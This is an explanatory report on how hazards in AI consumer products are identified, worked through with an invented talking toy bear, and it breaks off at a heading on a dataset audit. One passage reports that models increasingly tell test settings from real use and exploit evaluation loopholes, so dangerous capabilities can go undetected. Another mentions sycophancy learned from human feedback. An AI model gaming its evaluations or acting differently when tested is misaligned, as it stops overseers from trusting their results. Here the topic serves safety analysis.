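# Hazard identification in AI development and the protection of consumers

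## What counts as a hazard in an AI product, and where do hazards enter?

Hazard identification is the search, before a product goes on sale, for the ways it could hurt someone. Makers of kettles, cots and power tools have done this for decades, and regulators and standards bodies have settled on a vocabulary for it. Companies now also sell products that hold a conversation: chatbots, companion apps (chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner), toys that talk back, and household devices with AI inside. Many of these run on a general-purpose model, an AI model that one company trains for many tasks and that other companies often build into their own products. The existing vocabulary fits these products fairly well, but the existing methods of finding hazards fit less well because of how companies make the products and how the products behave after they are sold.

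### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

The standard definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft product standards. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether an event triggers it, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

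Suppose the owner of a kitchen speaker with a voice assistant asks how to remove a stain from the sink, and the assistant suggests adding an acid descaler to bleach, a mixture that gives off chlorine gas. The harm would be injured lungs. The hazard is the assistant's tendency to give that advice, which exists from the day the speaker leaves the factory, even if nobody ever asks. The risk depends on how many owners ask about cleaning, how often the answer is wrong, how many people follow it, and how severe the injuries are. An incident is an event in which an AI product caused harm or came close to it. If one owner mixes the two liquids and starts coughing, that is an incident, even if the owner feels fine an hour later. ISO/IEC have no entry for "incident"; their nearest term is "hazardous event", which means an event that can cause harm.

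Their definition of harm fits lung damage better than it fits the harm done by a speaker that leaks a family's conversations or a companion app that deepens a lonely user's depression. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from Britain's product regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), uses a broader definition that includes physical, mental, social and economic damage. AI products need a similarly broad definition that covers injury or damage to a person's body, mind, money, privacy or rights.

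### Hazards without a broken part

Engineers usually label a hazard by its origin or by the injury it threatens. The vocabulary of IEC, the international body for electrical standards, gives "electric shock hazard", "crushing hazard" and "drowning hazard" as examples. These labels refer to something in the object, such as a live wire or a blade. European guidelines that OPSS quote go further and call a hazard an "intrinsic property of the product". The bleach advice is hard to describe that way, because it appears only when somebody asks, and the same question might get a sound answer nine times out of ten.

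A different definition comes from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback between the parts of a system, including people. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard as "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a leak of sensitive information. In their example, a chemical plant's release of toxic material is a hazard even when the wind carries the cloud away from the town, because the designers control the plant but not the wind. Similarly, the maker of the kitchen speaker can do something about an assistant that gives directions for producing toxic gas, but not about a small bathroom with the window shut.

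The STPA definition suits software because it does not require anything to break. Leveson and Thomas collect accidents in which every part worked as designed. Rental cars on Washington state ferries once would not start on arrival because the rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars on a ferry do. In Moscow in 2012, an airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not detect the ground, and the thrust reversers stayed locked. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method that lists how each part can fail, is poorly suited to both cases because no part failed.

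Like the ferry and the airliner, an AI model can operate exactly as its training shaped it and still lead to a hazard. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes this point about people losing control of AI systems, but it also applies to a kitchen speaker. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) gives a reason to look beyond the model as well. In a real product, the model operates among other software, staff and company rules, and its abilities are partly probabilistic, which makes hazards harder to spot and predict. *E-LENS* (2025) distinguishes between safe states, hazard states in which no loss has yet occurred, and loss states, so a speaker could be in a hazard state for a year without anyone complaining.

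The definition is too broad on its own, because almost any state can lead to a loss in bad enough surroundings. Even a chatbot answering questions would qualify. Leveson and Thomas avoid this by requiring that a hazard be a state the designers want to prevent. An aircraft in flight might crash, but being in flight is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. They also keep causes such as "brake failure" off the list of hazards, since naming a part too early makes other causes easy to overlook. For the speaker, the dangerous directions are the hazard, and a faulty content filter is a possible cause. It is less clear what counts as a hazard for a companion app, because a user's emotional attachment is both what the company sells and a plausible route to harm.

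This is consistent with the older wording, because a product state that could lead to harm in bad circumstances is one kind of potential source of harm.

### Finding, estimating, judging and controlling

People often use "risk assessment" for four separate tasks. ISO/IEC lists them in order, after a preliminary step in which the maker works out who will use the product, what they will use it for, and how they might predictably misuse it.

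- Identification means noticing that the assistant can recommend a dangerous mixture at all.
- Estimation means working out how likely and how severe the harm is, for instance by asking a thousand cleaning questions in varied wording and counting the bad answers.
- Evaluation means deciding whether that risk is acceptable. The yardstick is "the current values of society", so no measurement settles it alone.
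- Control means changing something: the model, a filter around it, the instructions in the box.

The process then repeats, because a control can create a new risk. For example, a filter that blocks every question about bleach also blocks a user who has already mixed it with another cleaner and wants to know what to do.

ISO/IEC and OPSS define the same terms differently, so two companies that both report a completed risk assessment may have done rather different work. ISO/IEC uses "risk analysis" to mean identification and estimation, and "risk assessment" to mean those steps plus the judgement about acceptability. OPSS uses "risk assessment" for the work up to the point where the assessor has categorised the level of risk, while its "risk analysis" can cover everything, including management and communication.

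Identification comes first, and later steps cannot make up for hazards it misses. If a company finds a hazard and accepts it, somebody can later question that decision, but there is no decision to question if the company never noticed the hazard. According to ISO/IEC, "safe" means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, and the public tends to misunderstand it as protected from all hazards.

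### Who makes, sells and oversees the product

The model developer trains the model, and the product maker builds it into a product and sells it. Sometimes one company does both. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's products to show the difference between a model and a system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. In other cases, one company builds a product, such as a customer-service chatbot, on another company's AI. The company that makes the kitchen speaker may never have seen the data from which its assistant learned about bleach, and the model developer may not know that the speaker exists.

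Retailers choose which products to stock and pass them on to consumers. Regulators, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in the United States and the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) in Britain, can act against dangerous goods. The CPSC may not be able to give AI much attention. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* describes more than a year of cuts, after which former staff feared the agency was weaker than ever.

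The consumer comes last and has the least information. ISO/IEC single out vulnerable consumers, whose age, literacy, health or lack of access to safety information puts them at greater risk. They also point out that employers can train workers and require protective equipment, but nobody does this for consumers at home.

### Where hazards enter

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from data collection to post-release updates. The stages overlap, and developers run tests throughout the later ones. A hazard can enter or go undetected at any point.

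In the first stage, data collection, a model developer gathers text, images and other material from across the internet, then cleans and filters it. Filters remove some harmful content but not all of it, so a forum post that recommends bleach and descaler for stubborn stains can end up in the training data.

In the first training phase, called pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. Its output about bleach, for instance, depends on patterns in these examples rather than on an entry someone wrote. Bengio and colleagues note that current systems do worse in languages that appear less often in the training data. An assistant that gives sound cleaning advice in English may therefore give bad advice in Welsh.

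Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer rewards the model for outputs that people prefer. If those people prefer agreeable answers, the model learns to agree with users, even with an owner who is sure that bleach and descaler work best together.

Developers typically alternate post-training with testing until the results meet their specification. Testing adds no behaviour to the model, but a model can pass despite being hazardous. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Testers can also miss hazards if they type all their cleaning questions in full sentences and never try the mumbled, incomplete questions of a person in a hurry.

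Next, the product maker combines the model with a microphone, a loudspeaker, standing instructions and perhaps a filter. Suppose the maker limits spoken answers to two sentences because long ones bore people, and the model puts its warning about fumes in the third. The owner hears the recipe but not the warning, even though the model and the limit both worked as intended.

After release, people nobody planned for will use the product. A maker may test a smart speaker with adult cooks, but in many homes it will also answer a seven-year-old. ISO/IEC expect makers to allow for such users, and include the predictable behaviour of children, older people and people with disabilities in "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

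After release, developers keep adjusting the system by fine-tuning it further or connecting it to databases of recent facts. When the model developer replaces the model with a new version, a kitchen smart speaker that runs on it also changes, even though the owner has not bought a new device and the manufacturer may not have tested the new model.

### Why a kettle is easier to examine

Hazards are harder to list for an AI product than for a kettle, because people can say anything to it, in any order and any language. A kettle takes only water, electricity and the press of a switch, so an engineer can list most of the ways it goes wrong (it boils dry, the thermostat sticks, a toddler pulls the cord), test a sample, and expect the ten-thousandth kettle to behave like the first. Testers of an AI product can try only some of the possible inputs, and a hazard may lie in wordings that nobody tried.

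Models learn their tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions, as Bengio and colleagues explain, so an inspector cannot check the answer about bleach against a specification, as one would check a thermostat. This became a practical problem only recently. The American regulator's first study of the subject, CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products*, is a staff document dated 19 May 2021 that the Commission had neither reviewed nor accepted. It proposes four questions: whether a product contains AI, what the AI does, how it affects consumers, and whether the next iteration is still safe once the AI has learned. These questions are still useful, but the description of the technology is out of date. The staff described AI as "if/then/else" logic whose workings they could learn to assess, and a language model has no such list of rules to read.

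The staff were rightly more worried about products changing after sale, including through over-the-air updates. At a forum that CPSC held in March 2021, panellists gave examples of products that had changed in response to their users, and said such products were difficult to evaluate after an incident. By the time an investigator buys the same speaker, the version that gave the advice may no longer exist. A follow-up report of 24 August 2022, which Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Report Outlines Steps for AI/ML Safety Reviews* (2022) summarises, would have the agency monitor whether the AI "evolves beyond safe parameters". Somebody first has to set those parameters, which is much harder for a conversation than for the temperature of a kettle's handle, where the parameter is a number. The agency has also looked at smart toys. CPSC's *Toys and Childrens Products* lists a hazard analysis of them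 from January 2022, and its *Other Technical Reports* lists a June 2025 study that observed children with them.

Harm from an AI product can also build up slowly. Each message from a companion app may look kind on its own, while over several months the user stops seeing friends. A tester who reads one exchange at a time would pass them all. The ISO/IEC guide mentions only in a brief note on its scope that safety can concern long-term health consequences. Parents can have similar trouble noticing harm. "If a toy breaks, we know it right away," Teresa Murray of the consumer group U.S. PIRG says in Consumers' Checkbook's *Unsafe Toys*, and she adds that a parent does not necessarily know when a chatbot has had a bad conversation with a child.

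In Britain, OPSS's *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence on product safety* (2022) drew on interviews, a workshop and published work, and identified autonomy, data needs, opacity and mutability as the core characteristics of AI. The update, OPSS (2024), found limited evidence of concrete harm and judged many of the risks theoretical. The regulator's July 2025 summary of that update, *AI’s Evolving Role in Product Safety* (2025), reports a growing body of evidence of non-physical harm, such as violations of privacy, but only limited evidence of physical harm.

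That is less reassuring than it sounds. The 2024 update rested on desk research alone, done from May to September of that year, when tools for reporting AI incidents were still in development. OPSS also found that market data group AI products with "smart" products that don't use AI, so nobody could calculate the rate of known incidents per AI product in use. The harms for which evidence is growing also leave no burn, cut or broken part for an investigator to examine.

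## How do engineers search a product design for hazards?

Hazard analysis is a structured procedure for finding hazards and tracing their causes. Engineers developed several versions for weapons, chemical plants and aircraft long before companies put language models in toys. In each version, a team answers a long series of narrow questions about every part, flow or command in a design, rather than just asking whether anyone can think of a problem. Four of the best known are FMEA, HAZOP, fault tree analysis and STPA. They have different starting points, so they tend to reveal different hazards.

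An invented product, with invented figures, makes the differences easier to see. A small company sells a talking bear for children aged three to six. The child squeezes a paw and speaks. Software in the bear turns the speech into text and sends it over the family's Wi-Fi to a general-purpose model, which another company trained and runs. The model's reply goes through a filter that blocks unsuitable content, and a loudspeaker in the bear's chest plays whatever the filter lets through. Parents set a bedtime in a phone app.

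### FMEA: going through the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) first appeared in an American military standard in 1949, and the idea behind it has hardly changed since, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). Ford brought it into carmaking in the 1970s, and the car industry now requires it.

The work starts with a team from several departments, since the person who chose the loudspeaker may know nothing about the filter. The team lists the parts of the product and what each one should do. For each part, it writes down how the part could fail to do its job (the failure mode), how that would affect the user (the effect) and why it would happen (the cause). It also notes what the company already does to prevent the cause or catch the fault. Then it gives three ratings, each from 1 to 10.

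- Severity measures how bad the effect is. A 10 can mean danger to a person without warning, and a 1 means that hardly anyone would notice.
- Occurrence measures how often the cause arises.
- Detection runs the opposite way from what its name suggests: a 1 means that the company's checks will almost certainly catch the fault, and a 10 that they will almost certainly miss it.

Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. An FMEA can run to hundreds of lines, so the team works down from the highest number until it runs out of time or money. Two lines for the bear might look like this.

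| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Passes a reply that treats pills as sweets | Child eats medicine | Child calls pills "sweeties", so the topic looks harmless | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Speech recognition | Picks the wrong word | Bear answers a question nobody asked, and the child is annoyed | Software learned mostly from adult voices | 3 | 8 | 4 | 96 |

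Barsalou notes that the same event can belong in the cause, failure mode or effect column, depending on the analyst's place in the chain. The company that supplies the filter would call the missed word a failure mode, while the company that sells the bear might call it a cause.

### When annoyance outranks poisoning

A team that works down this list will fix the misheard words before it deals with the pills. Multiplying the three ratings gives severity no more weight than the other two, so a frequent fault can rank above one that could kill a child.

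The obvious fixes don't help much. Some organisations leave out detection and multiply only severity by occurrence, which gives 18 for the pills and 24 for the misheard word, so the misheard word still ranks higher. Some customers demand action on every line above a fixed threshold, but with a threshold of 100, the bear's maker would not have to act on either fault. Part of the trouble is that the ratings are ranks rather than quantities. Multiplying them treats eating medicine as exactly three times as bad as a wrong answer about dinosaurs, when the ratings show only that it is worse.

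Car engineers had already noticed this problem. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, explains that under the older practice, a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the multiplied number was. That rule alone would require attention to the line about the pills. In its FMEA manual, AIAG (2008), the American car industry's standards group, suggested that companies stop using the multiplied number as their main measure of risk. In 2019 the American and German industry groups published a joint handbook that replaced the multiplication with a lookup table called Action Priority. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, then included the method in its own FMEA standard.

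The table rates each fault high, medium or low, giving most weight to severity, less to occurrence and least to detection. A high rating requires an improvement or a written justification for not making one. A medium rating should have one or the other, and a low rating needs neither. Barsalou compares a fault rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection with another rated 2, 6 and 10. Both sets of ratings multiply to 120, but the table rates the life-threatening fault high and the barely noticeable one low.

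Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of the three ratings to see whether the table would save work. A company using the table would make about as many improvements as with a threshold of 100 if it acted on both high and medium ratings, and fewer if it acted only on high ones. The table therefore helps mainly by changing which faults get attention.

Even a better table needs accurate ratings, which are hard to get for the bear. The maker gave the pills a 5 for detection because it had tested the filter. But testers who type adult sentences are unlikely to try a three-year-old's word for medicine, so a 7 seems more accurate. A 7 would put the fault in a cell that the table marks high. The occurrence rating is even less certain because the bear's maker has no record of how often similar faults have occurred, whereas a carmaker can look up how often similar hinges came back under warranty.

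### HAZOP and fault trees

FMEA requires something to fail, which presupposes that each part has a clear job. HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, loosens this requirement. It comes from the chemical industry, where a team takes one flow at a time, such as coolant in a pipe, and combines it with a fixed set of guide words like "more", "less" and "late". Leveson and Thomas point out that HAZOP starts from a deviation rather than a failure, and a deviation can happen when nothing is broken.

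In the bear, speech is what flows. "More" applied to loudness leads to a speaker that is too loud for a child who sleeps with the bear against one ear. "Less" applied to the child's question leads to a microphone that misses the opening words, so that "Is it bad to eat berries from the garden?" reaches the model as "eat berries from the garden" and gets a cheerful reply. "Late" leads to a worse hazard. A child asks whether fish like water, but the Wi-Fi is slow, and the answer, "Yes, of course!", arrives only after she has asked whether she can touch the oven, so she may take it as permission.

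Software engineers have their own version, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Commission" means that the system does something nobody asked for, and "value" means that the information is wrong. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used SHARD with STPA on a two-armed robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray. Clinicians and patient representatives helped to map the procedure first. Many of the hazards the team found could occur without any component failing, because they came from actions at the wrong moment or from people or software misreading the system's state. The team warns that such an analysis is much less useful if the finished product differs from the design on paper. A bear whose model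 changes with every update from another company would have this problem constantly.

Fault tree analysis works backwards from one unwanted event to its possible causes. The team writes the event at the top of a page and works down through whatever would have to happen first. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. For the event "child hears that pills are sweets", the model has to produce a reply saying so AND the reply has to get past the filter. The reply gets past if the filter fails to detect the topic OR if the filter is offline and the bear plays replies unchecked.

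If the team can estimate the probability of each cause, it can calculate the probability of the event at the top. Suppose the model produces such a reply in one conversation out of 10,000, and the filter misses one bad reply out of 50. Multiplying the two gives a probability of one in 500,000. If the bears in use hold half a million conversations a day in total, one child a day would hear the sentence on average.

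The multiplication is only valid if the filter's misses are independent of the model's mistakes. Here they are closely related, because the word "sweeties" causes both. If the filter misses every reply of this kind, the figure goes back to one in 10,000, which is fifty children a day. Leveson and Thomas describe a real case from aviation. The manufacturer of a lithium-ion battery had calculated that its cells would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The smoke protection had a similar weakness, because its valves needed electricity from a unit that the same malfunction shut down.

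### STPA: starting from the harm

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a team starts with the outcomes it wants to avoid and examines the product's parts later. In the four steps Leveson and Thomas set out, the team names the losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who controls what, looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and works out how each of those commands could come about.

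The bear's maker might list three losses. A child is injured or poisoned (L1). A child suffers distress or loses sleep (L2). A family's private conversations reach strangers (L3). The hazards are states of the whole product that could lead there:

- H1: The bear gives a child directions that would injure anyone who followed them (L1).
- H2: The bear keeps a conversation going after the bedtime that the parent set (L2).
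- H3: A child tells the bear about an injury or a danger, and no adult finds out (L1, L2).
- H4: The bear sends recordings to people whom the parents have not approved (L3).

The labels in brackets link each hazard to the loss it could cause. The handbook recommends stopping at about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later. It also recommends avoiding the word "unsafe", because a hazard such as "the bear behaves unsafely" is too vague to use in the next step. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint on the design. For example, H3 becomes "when a child reports an injury or a danger, an adult must find out".

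A team going through the bear's parts list looking for possible failures would probably miss H3, because no part is meant to inform an adult of anything.

### Who controls what

The diagram in the second step, called a control structure, shows commands going down the page and information coming back up. In the bear's diagram, the product maker is at the top and writes the model's standing instructions, sets the filter's rules and sends out updates. The parent sets the bedtime and can switch the bear off. The model produces replies, the filter passes or blocks them, and the software inside the bear opens the microphone, plays the replies and ends conversations. The child is at the bottom. An arrow means only that somebody can send a command, and Leveson and Thomas stress that it doesn't imply obedience. For example, a four-year-old can squeeze the paw again after the bear ends a conversation.

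Drawing the upward arrows, which represent feedback, reveals gaps. The parent's app reports minutes of use but not what the child said. The model receives only text, so it can't detect crying or a smoke alarm in the background. The filter checks one reply at a time and has no record of earlier ones. The product maker receives only crash reports and occasional angry reviews. The diagram omits the model developer, which can replace the model but receives no information that the user is four years old.

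Missing feedback of this sort is common in software. Engineers at Google use STPA to prevent outages, and Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most developers there design the commands carefully but spend little or no time on the information that comes back. In one diagram with only four boxes, the team saw at once that a controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions.

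People also need feedback. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, though the same pedals held up in real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots pressed the pedals longer and harder than necessary. An engineer who looked only at the broken pedals would have missed this cause and ordered stronger ones.

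### One command, four ways to go wrong

In the third step, the team considers four ways each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. The command may be absent when it is needed. It may come when it should not. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also last too long or stop too soon. The table applies these four cases to "end the conversation", a command from the bear's own software.

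| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The bear does not end the conversation when the parent's bedtime passes | H2 |
| Given | The bear ends the conversation just after a child says she has swallowed a battery | H3 |
| Wrong time or order | The bear ends the conversation before it has told the child to fetch an adult | H3 |
| Wrong duration | The bear keeps conversations closed for only ten minutes after bedtime, and the child starts another at 2 a.m. | H2 |

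Every entry names a situation, which determines whether the command is dangerous. Ending a conversation is usually harmless, but it is dangerous when a child has swallowed a battery. The entry on duration applies only because this bear keeps the conversation closed for a period. If "end" were a momentary signal, the team would mark that row as not applicable and examine the command "start a conversation" instead.

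The fourth step is to explain why the bear might hang up on a child who has swallowed a battery. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to examine the rules the controller follows, the information it has, and the routes by which it receives information and sends commands. For example, the bedtime timer might override everything else, the speech software might transcribe "I swallowed a battery" as something about a bakery, or the bear might send an alert to a parent's phone that is turned off.

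The bear can also fail to respond to the child's sentence when the filter, the timer and the model all work as their designers intended. The filter also checks what children say, and it blocks the sentence because it mentions a dangerous object, so the model receives nothing. After thirty seconds without a reply, the bear's software treats the child as gone and politely ends the conversation.

The team can then write a requirement specific enough to test: *When a child says that they have swallowed something, are hurt or are in danger, the bear must within five seconds tell the child to fetch an adult and send an alert to the parent's phone, and it must not end the conversation until the parent has acknowledged the alert.* A vague requirement such as "The bear must respond appropriately to emergencies" would be useless, because two testers could disagree about whether the bear had met it.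 To test the specific version, a tester can play recordings of real children saying such things, before and after bedtime, with the phone on and off, and count how often the bear fails.

The count needs a target, and the handbook's aircraft examples don't give one for speech software that will sometimes mishear. If the bear missed one emergency in a hundred, a test with 300 independent recordings would still show no misses about one time in twenty. A test of that size with no misses is therefore decent evidence that the miss rate is below one per cent, provided the recordings resemble what children say. Deciding whether one per cent is good enough requires a judgement about acceptable risk.

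An outage at Google in 2021 followed a similar course. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, describes a program that reduced the computing resources set aside for a service whenever the service seemed to use less than its share. The dangerous command was a reduction below what the service needed. Engineers had paid more attention to the rule for making reductions than to the usage figures that fed it. One day the figures for a critical service came out far too low, and the program scheduled a large cut, as it was designed to do. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could step in, but no alert went out about the pending cut, and the service went down when the delay ended. The bear's alert to a switched-off phone would fail in the same way, because nobody would know to step in.

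### What each method finds and misses

A slide published by INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, sorts the methods by the kind of problem they cover. FMEA covers faults that make a product unreliable but not unsafe. STPA covers behaviour that is unsafe even though nothing has become unreliable. Fault trees, HAZOP and STPA all cover problems that are both. In the bear, a crackling loudspeaker is only unreliable, saying goodbye on schedule to a child in trouble is only unsafe, and an overheating battery is both.

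FMEA does find dangerous faults, including the pills. Its strength is that it makes a team look at every part, even dull ones like the seam that holds the battery pocket shut. One weakness, according to Barsalou, is that it doesn't consider failure modes that result from several events occurring together. Fault trees do cover such combinations, but only for one top event at a time, and somebody has to think of that event first. HAZOP and its software version are good at finding problems with timing and wrong values, but only within the flows that the team has drawn.

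STPA can miss physical hazards, which matter for toys. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure, the method's diagram of commands and feedback, doesn't usually capture purely physical relations, such as how close two components sit or how fire spreads. It wouldn't show that the bear's eye could come off and choke a toddler, so a company that used only STPA could write excellent rules for the bear's conversation and still miss a loose eye.

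The handbook makes a much stronger claim for STPA. According to Leveson and Thomas, many evaluations have compared it with the older methods, and in all of them STPA found every cause the others found and more, at a much lower cost. Some caution seems sensible, because Leveson developed the method and the evidence they cite consists of presentations at its own workshops. The claim about extra causes is still plausible, because STPA directs analysts to software, people and missing information, which the older methods cover less thoroughly. The claim about cost is harder to reconcile with what others report.

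The four procedures list potentially hazardous situations, but none can establish what the model will say to a child. Testers then have to try those situations on the real product, partly through red teaming, in which they deliberately provoke bad behaviour.

### Trials on software and machine learning

Rismani and colleagues did much of the early work on hazard analysis for machine learning. Their paper *From Silos to Systems* considers the software and people around a model as well as the model itself. From 2021 onwards they examined FMEA and STPA as ways to find social and ethical harms, and in 2023 they turned to the development of text-to-image models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reviews this and similar research and reports that the structured methods revealed a wider range of hazards and could be useful at any stage of development.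 The same research found that the methods were too slow and required too much paperwork for teams that release software quickly, and that many developers lacked the training to use them.

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) reported similar obstacles to hazard analysis in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*. In their early findings, from eleven interviews and nine survey responses, practitioners cited poor tools, company culture, time pressure in competitive markets and a bad fit with modern development practice. They also reported that AI adds a further obstacle because machine-learning systems do not behave the same way every time.

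Hong and colleagues applied a modified STPA to a deliberately harmless example, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They used a language model to help generate ideas and listed 20 groups of people the app could affect, from hikers to local businesses. They identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for these groups, then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions, which they say they would not have anticipated otherwise.

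The later steps also led the engineers to improve their own safeguards. They had planned a dashboard to monitor the app, but when they went through the ways a command can go wrong, they noticed that nothing ensured anyone would look at it, or keep looking after too many false alarms. They then proposed automatic alerts, a process for filtering out false ones, and a monthly check on the person responsible.

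A product team probably could not work with a list of 50 hazards. That is five times what Leveson and Thomas recommend, and the list mixes complaints about quality, such as weak personalisation, with dangers on a mountain. Hong and colleagues concede that some of the harms were minor or far-fetched and that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. They followed up only three of the hazards. Theirs is a position paper with one worked example, so it does not compare the method with another or give evidence that the hazards they found would have hurt anyone.

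The most encouraging figures come from Google and concern outages. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a 2021 account of a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects whose discovery at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is little labour for a company whose services billions of people use. However, the estimate is Google's own, made afterwards, and Mylius gives no figure for what the same engineers would have found by another method.

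Google kept using the method, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that its later analyses took weeks of engineers' time each and uncovered hundreds of scenarios, which the company could deal with before they caused an outage. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) shows that two Google employees were still teaching the method in March 2026. Preventing an outage is different from protecting a child, but the faults are similar in that a program acts on bad information and nobody who could step in knows about it.

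### What AI companies say about their own search

The bear's maker can analyse its own filter, app and timer, but for the model it depends on what the model's developer has looked for. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, documents that state which dangerous abilities would trigger extra precautions and what those precautions would be. Mylius examined how the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI approach finding hazards. The frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but none describes a systematic method.

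The finding dates from September 2025 and rests on documents from 2024 and 2025, so it may not hold for later editions. It covers only what the companies publish, and a developer could regularly run a thorough FMEA without mentioning it. The frameworks also deal mainly with very large harms, so a developer may handle everyday consumer hazards elsewhere.

A workshop can produce an excellent list, but an outsider who reads it can't tell what the participants failed to consider. With an STPA, a reader can check whether the team examined each command. The bear's maker can't learn from a sentence about expert workshops whether anybody considered a four-year-old user who calls pills sweeties. Mylius recommends that developers name their method in their frameworks. Those without one should try STPA on a single threat with one or two people, track the cost and compare the results with what their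 current process found. A published trial of that kind would be far better evidence than anything available so far.

### Cost, judgement and missing probabilities

The usual objection to this kind of analysis is that it takes too long. Mylius replies that a company can start with the losses it cares about most, reuse much of the analysis for the next product, and save money because defects cost more to fix the later they are found. Google's figures partly support this reply. But Holthaus, a technical writer who helps teach STPA at Google, describes how hard it was to spread the method there. Registration for a three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees liked the workshop but didn't then try the method on their own systems. Google had this difficulty even with in-house experts and tailor-made examples, so a toy company with a dozen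 employees will probably need to hire someone to help.

A second worry is that the result depends on who does the analysis. Drawing a useful control structure takes practice and guidance, and Holthaus found that two days were too short to teach people how much detail to include. Leveson and Thomas answer that many mistakes correct themselves, since an analyst who labels a command as feedback, for example, will usually find the same problem a step later under the other label. They also say that the list of four types of dangerous command is provably complete.

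The types may well be complete, but the situations are limited to those the team thinks of, such as the swallowed battery in the table for the bear. If the team forgets that a nine-year-old brother also plays with the bear and teaches it rude words, no later step will add him to the diagram. FMEA has the same weakness, since its scores also depend on people's judgement, and an informal workshop leaves less of a record for the next person to check. This weakness is a good reason to have a second team review the diagram rather than go without one.

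STPA deliberately omits probabilities. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method and tell analysts to keep a dangerous command on the list even when a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may not work. The links back to losses allow some ranking, so that anything marked L1 can come before anything marked L3, but they don't show how often each L1 entry will happen.

Mylius replies that rare and severe events have no past record to calculate from, so expert judgement may be the best anyone can do. That is persuasive for catastrophes without precedent but less so for the bear, because its maker can record a few hundred children, play their questions to the product and count how often it gives a dangerous answer. The resulting estimate would be better than the 2 in the occurrence column, which was not based on measurement, though it would be rough and would go out of date once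 the model changes.

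## What hazards arise from training data and training methods, and how are they found?

The maker of the talking bear rents a model that an AI developer trained. Some of the bear's hazards therefore come from the text, pictures and recordings that the developer gathered, or from the methods it used to make the raw model polite. The bear's maker usually can't inspect the data or the methods, and even the developer finds some of these hazards much more easily in the data than in the finished model.

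### Illegal images

Photographs of child sexual abuse are the clearest example of material that a training set should not contain. Possessing them is generally a crime, and each new copy harms the child again. They may also affect what an image model can produce, though how much is uncertain.

Companies look for such images mainly by hash matching. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes from known abuse images, so a company can compare the hashes of its own files with these lists without anyone having to look at the files. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches a resized copy. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearinghouse for reports of such material. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*,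 NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before they add its hash to the shared list, and they had shared more than 12.1 million hashes by the end of 2025.

*CaseLinker* (2026) points out that hash lists can't detect images that nobody has listed yet. For those, a company needs a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an image is to show abuse. Classifiers make more mistakes than hash lists, so a person with legal permission has to check what they flag.

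### The LAION-5B audit

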